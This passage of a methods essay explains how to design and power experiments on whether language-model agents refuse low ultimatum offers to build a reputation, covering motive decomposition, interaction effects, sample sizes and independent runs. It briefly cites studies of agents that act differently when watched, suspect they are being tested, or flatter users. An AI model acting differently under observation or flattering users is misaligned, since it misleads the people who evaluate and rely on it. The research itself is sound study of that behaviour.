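If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the researcher can conclude that the opportunity to earn a reputation raised refusals by 13 points. The other 3 points of the public–private gap are an effect of being watched, because a 3-point gap also appears where the agent has nothing to gain. The invented rates of 65 and 49 percent match the rounded rates for the GPT-4o agents studied by Cross and colleagues. Their experiment had no cells in which agents were watched but couldn't benefit, so some of their 16-point gap could also be an effect of being watched.

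In the side tests for the mixed case, private refusals fell from 49 to 29 percent when a computer chose the offer at random, so 20 percentage points depended on the proposer having chosen the offer. The agents burned money in 6 percent of runs, barely more than the assumed error rate, so spite alone was rarely strong enough to explain a refusal. Showing the policy made almost no difference. The refusals that remained when offers were random could come from inequity aversion, a fixed rule or habit.

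### Why the motives can't be divided into shares

Motives can reinforce or duplicate each other, and then their separate effects don't add up to the total. So the 13-point effect of reputation doesn't show that reputation accounts for 13 of the 65 points, or a fifth of the refusals.

Suppose an agent refuses when its motives for refusing are together worth more than the $2 it gives up. With a ρ of 0.15, taking $8 from an unkind proposer is worth $1.20 to it, and with an α of 0.15, closing a $6 gap is worth $0.90. The total is $2.10, so it refuses. Removing either motive would make it accept, so each would get credit for the whole refusal, and the shares would total 200 percent. If each motive were worth $2.40, removing either one alone would change nothing, and the shares would total zero.

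Spite can likewise contribute to a refusal without showing up in the money-burning test. An agent with σ and α both equal to 0.15 refuses the $2 but does not pay to burn the innocent player's $8.

The same problem arises in groups. Each invented population below refuses 65 percent of offers when it can earn a reputation and 49 percent when it can't. "Other reasons" are reasons for refusing that would disappear if a lottery made the offer and a bonus closed the gap.

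| What the agents are like | Both present | Reputation removed | Other reasons removed | Both removed | Sum of the two separate drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% refuse only for other reasons, 16% only for reputation | 65 | 49 | 16 | 0 | 65 |
| 49% would refuse for either reason alone, 16% need both | 65 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 32 |
| 49% refuse only for other reasons, 16% need both | 65 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

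The simple subtraction is right only for the first population. An experiment that hides refusals but leaves the other reasons in place can't distinguish the three populations. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases with several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 percent.

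A better summary gives the refusal rate under every combination of removals. Another option is to fit a utility function to an agent's choices and use it to predict what the agent will do under new payoffs, as *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes for evaluating AI agents. For example, the agent with ρ and α both equal to 0.15 should accept any offer above about $2.07, so the fitted weights are wrong if it refuses $2.50.

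### When the interaction comes from the scale

Refusal rates can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, and this can create an interaction between factors that act separately. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* simulates a mentoring program that reduces resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. The effect is larger among on-site staff in percentage points, but larger among remote staff in log-odds, the scale that logistic regression uses.

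Suppose an agent isn't building a reputation, but each of the three conditions (a public refusal, more encounters, a lasting name) independently multiplies its odds of refusing by 7. If the odds are 1 to 343 with none of them, the agent refuses 0.3 percent of the time with none, 2 percent with one, 12.5 percent with two and 50 percent with all three. The three-way interaction is about 18 percentage points, larger than in the mixed case.

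The cells with two conditions distinguish this agent from a pure reputation-builder, because its refusals rise as conditions are added, while a pure reputation-builder refuses no more often with two conditions than with none. If seven cells have equal refusal rates and only the eighth is higher, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. The researcher should therefore publish all eight rates as well as the interaction.

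### How many runs

Start with the simplest comparison, 65 percent against 49 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, the usual approximation for the number of runs per cell is

n = 7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.16² ≈ 146.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, and the terms in parentheses are the variances of the two yes-or-no outcomes. A slightly more cautious formula gives 149, so about 150 independent runs per cell, or 300 in total, are enough.

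Detecting the interaction takes far more runs than comparing two cells because it combines eight noisy rates instead of two. A post on the statistics blog Data Colada shows that testing whether a second factor eliminates an effect takes at least twice as many participants per cell as detecting the effect, and that a three-way interaction takes four times as many. For a 16-point interaction, that means about 600 runs per cell, or 4,800 in total. The 13-point interaction in the mixed case would need about 920 per cell.

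The better-known rule that an interaction needs 16 times the sample of a main effect doesn't apply here. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that this figure assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect. Pure reputation-building predicts an interaction four times as large as the average effect of any single factor.

Psychologists have often used samples that were too small to detect interactions reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies and found a median power of 18 percent for detecting an interaction of typical size. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, cite an analysis in which 8 of 41 interaction findings replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings.

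Comparing the one cell where refusing benefits the agent with the average of the other seven takes fewer runs, about 80 per cell if the refusal rates are 65 and 49 percent. But three separate effects could also produce the difference, so the researcher still has to show that the other seven cells have similar rates.

### What counts as an independent run

Running the same prompt 150 times may not produce 150 observations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt. The runs can therefore estimate how often the model refuses that prompt. They are weaker evidence of how the model treats low offers in general, because all 150 share whatever quirks the prompt has.

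The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out, divides the number of runs by 1 + r(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per prompt and r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, with a correlation of 0.171. After correction, those responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

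With the same correlation, 150 runs spread over ten prompts would be equivalent to about 44 independent runs. More runs of those ten prompts would never raise that number above 58, so the experimenter needs more prompts. Rewording the same offer may not be enough, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. The new prompts should differ in substance, for example in what the players are dividing and why.

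Each situation should also appear in all eight cells, as in Chen's matched conditions, so that the researcher can calculate the interaction for each situation and average the results. A situation that raises refusals equally in every cell then doesn't affect the average, but one that changes the size of the interaction still does. A pilot should measure how much the interaction varies between situations, since Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that the low variability of models' answers can make a standard calculation far too optimistic.

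### Checks before believing a null result

If refusal rates are the same in all eight cells, the agent may not care about its reputation, or it may not have understood the game. To check for misunderstanding, the experimenter can first ask the agent who gets what after each choice. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an earlier study by Fontana and colleagues that checked models' understanding of the rules in a similar way.

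An agent may know the rules without acting on them. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of cooperation tests for language models, reputation systems worked better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. A stronger check is to offer the agent the $2 badge described earlier, tied to its current name, in all eight cells. An agent that understands the game and cares about its own money should buy the badge in only one cell. If its purchases don't follow that pattern, its flat refusal rates are no evidence against reputation-building.

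The agent also has to believe what the prompt says about privacy and about the other players. In *Trilemma* (2026), open-weight models acted as agents for five employees, and in 90 of 350 cases they said they suspected a test. Of the 26 suspicious agents working for one particular employee, 23 doubted that the people and the world were real. An agent that doubts the proposers exist has nobody to impress or harm. Experimenters can use the predictions from fresh copies described earlier to check whether the agent believes its choices are private, and similar questions to check whether it believes the proposers are real.

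Another useful check is to add the sentence "This is an experiment" to half of the prompts. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a similar note to a task where mentioning a donation biased models' answers. The note greatly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models had not already been treating the task as a test. If the sentence doesn't change refusals, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have suspected an experiment all along or may not care whether it is in one.

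A null result should also hold across several wordings. Teo tested one costly sanction under four labels: deduction, fee, points and punishment. Running all eight cells with each of several such labels would show whether an effect that is absent under one label appears under the others.

Losing $2 must also matter to the agent. A dollar in a prompt may be only a number to a language model, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested responded less to the price of punishing than people did. The experimenter can make the money a budget that the agent needs for a later task, then vary the offer to check that the agent values it. If the agent refuses $9 of $10 as readily as $2, it isn't taking the lost money into account, and the investment rule can't predict its behavior.

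Even after these checks, a statistically non-significant difference doesn't show that there is no difference. Data Colada criticizes a study of whether holding a pen between the teeth makes cartoons seem funnier for treating a non-significant interaction, with 21 people per cell, as evidence of no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points, and accept a null only if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10. If the true difference is zero and refusal rates are near 50 percent, the test needs about 430 independent runs per cell to have an 80 percent chance of passing for a simple comparison, and about 1,700 for the three-way interaction.

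The researcher should set the plan before collecting data, because extra runs are easy to add and the eight cells, three side tests and several wordings allow dozens of comparisons. Lin recommends naming one or a few primary tests in advance, correcting for their number, and labeling everything else exploratory. Here the primary test would be the three-way interaction. The plan should also set the number of runs, the 10-point margin and the rule for excluding agents that fail the comprehension check, since dropping agents after seeing their refusals could create an interaction or remove one.
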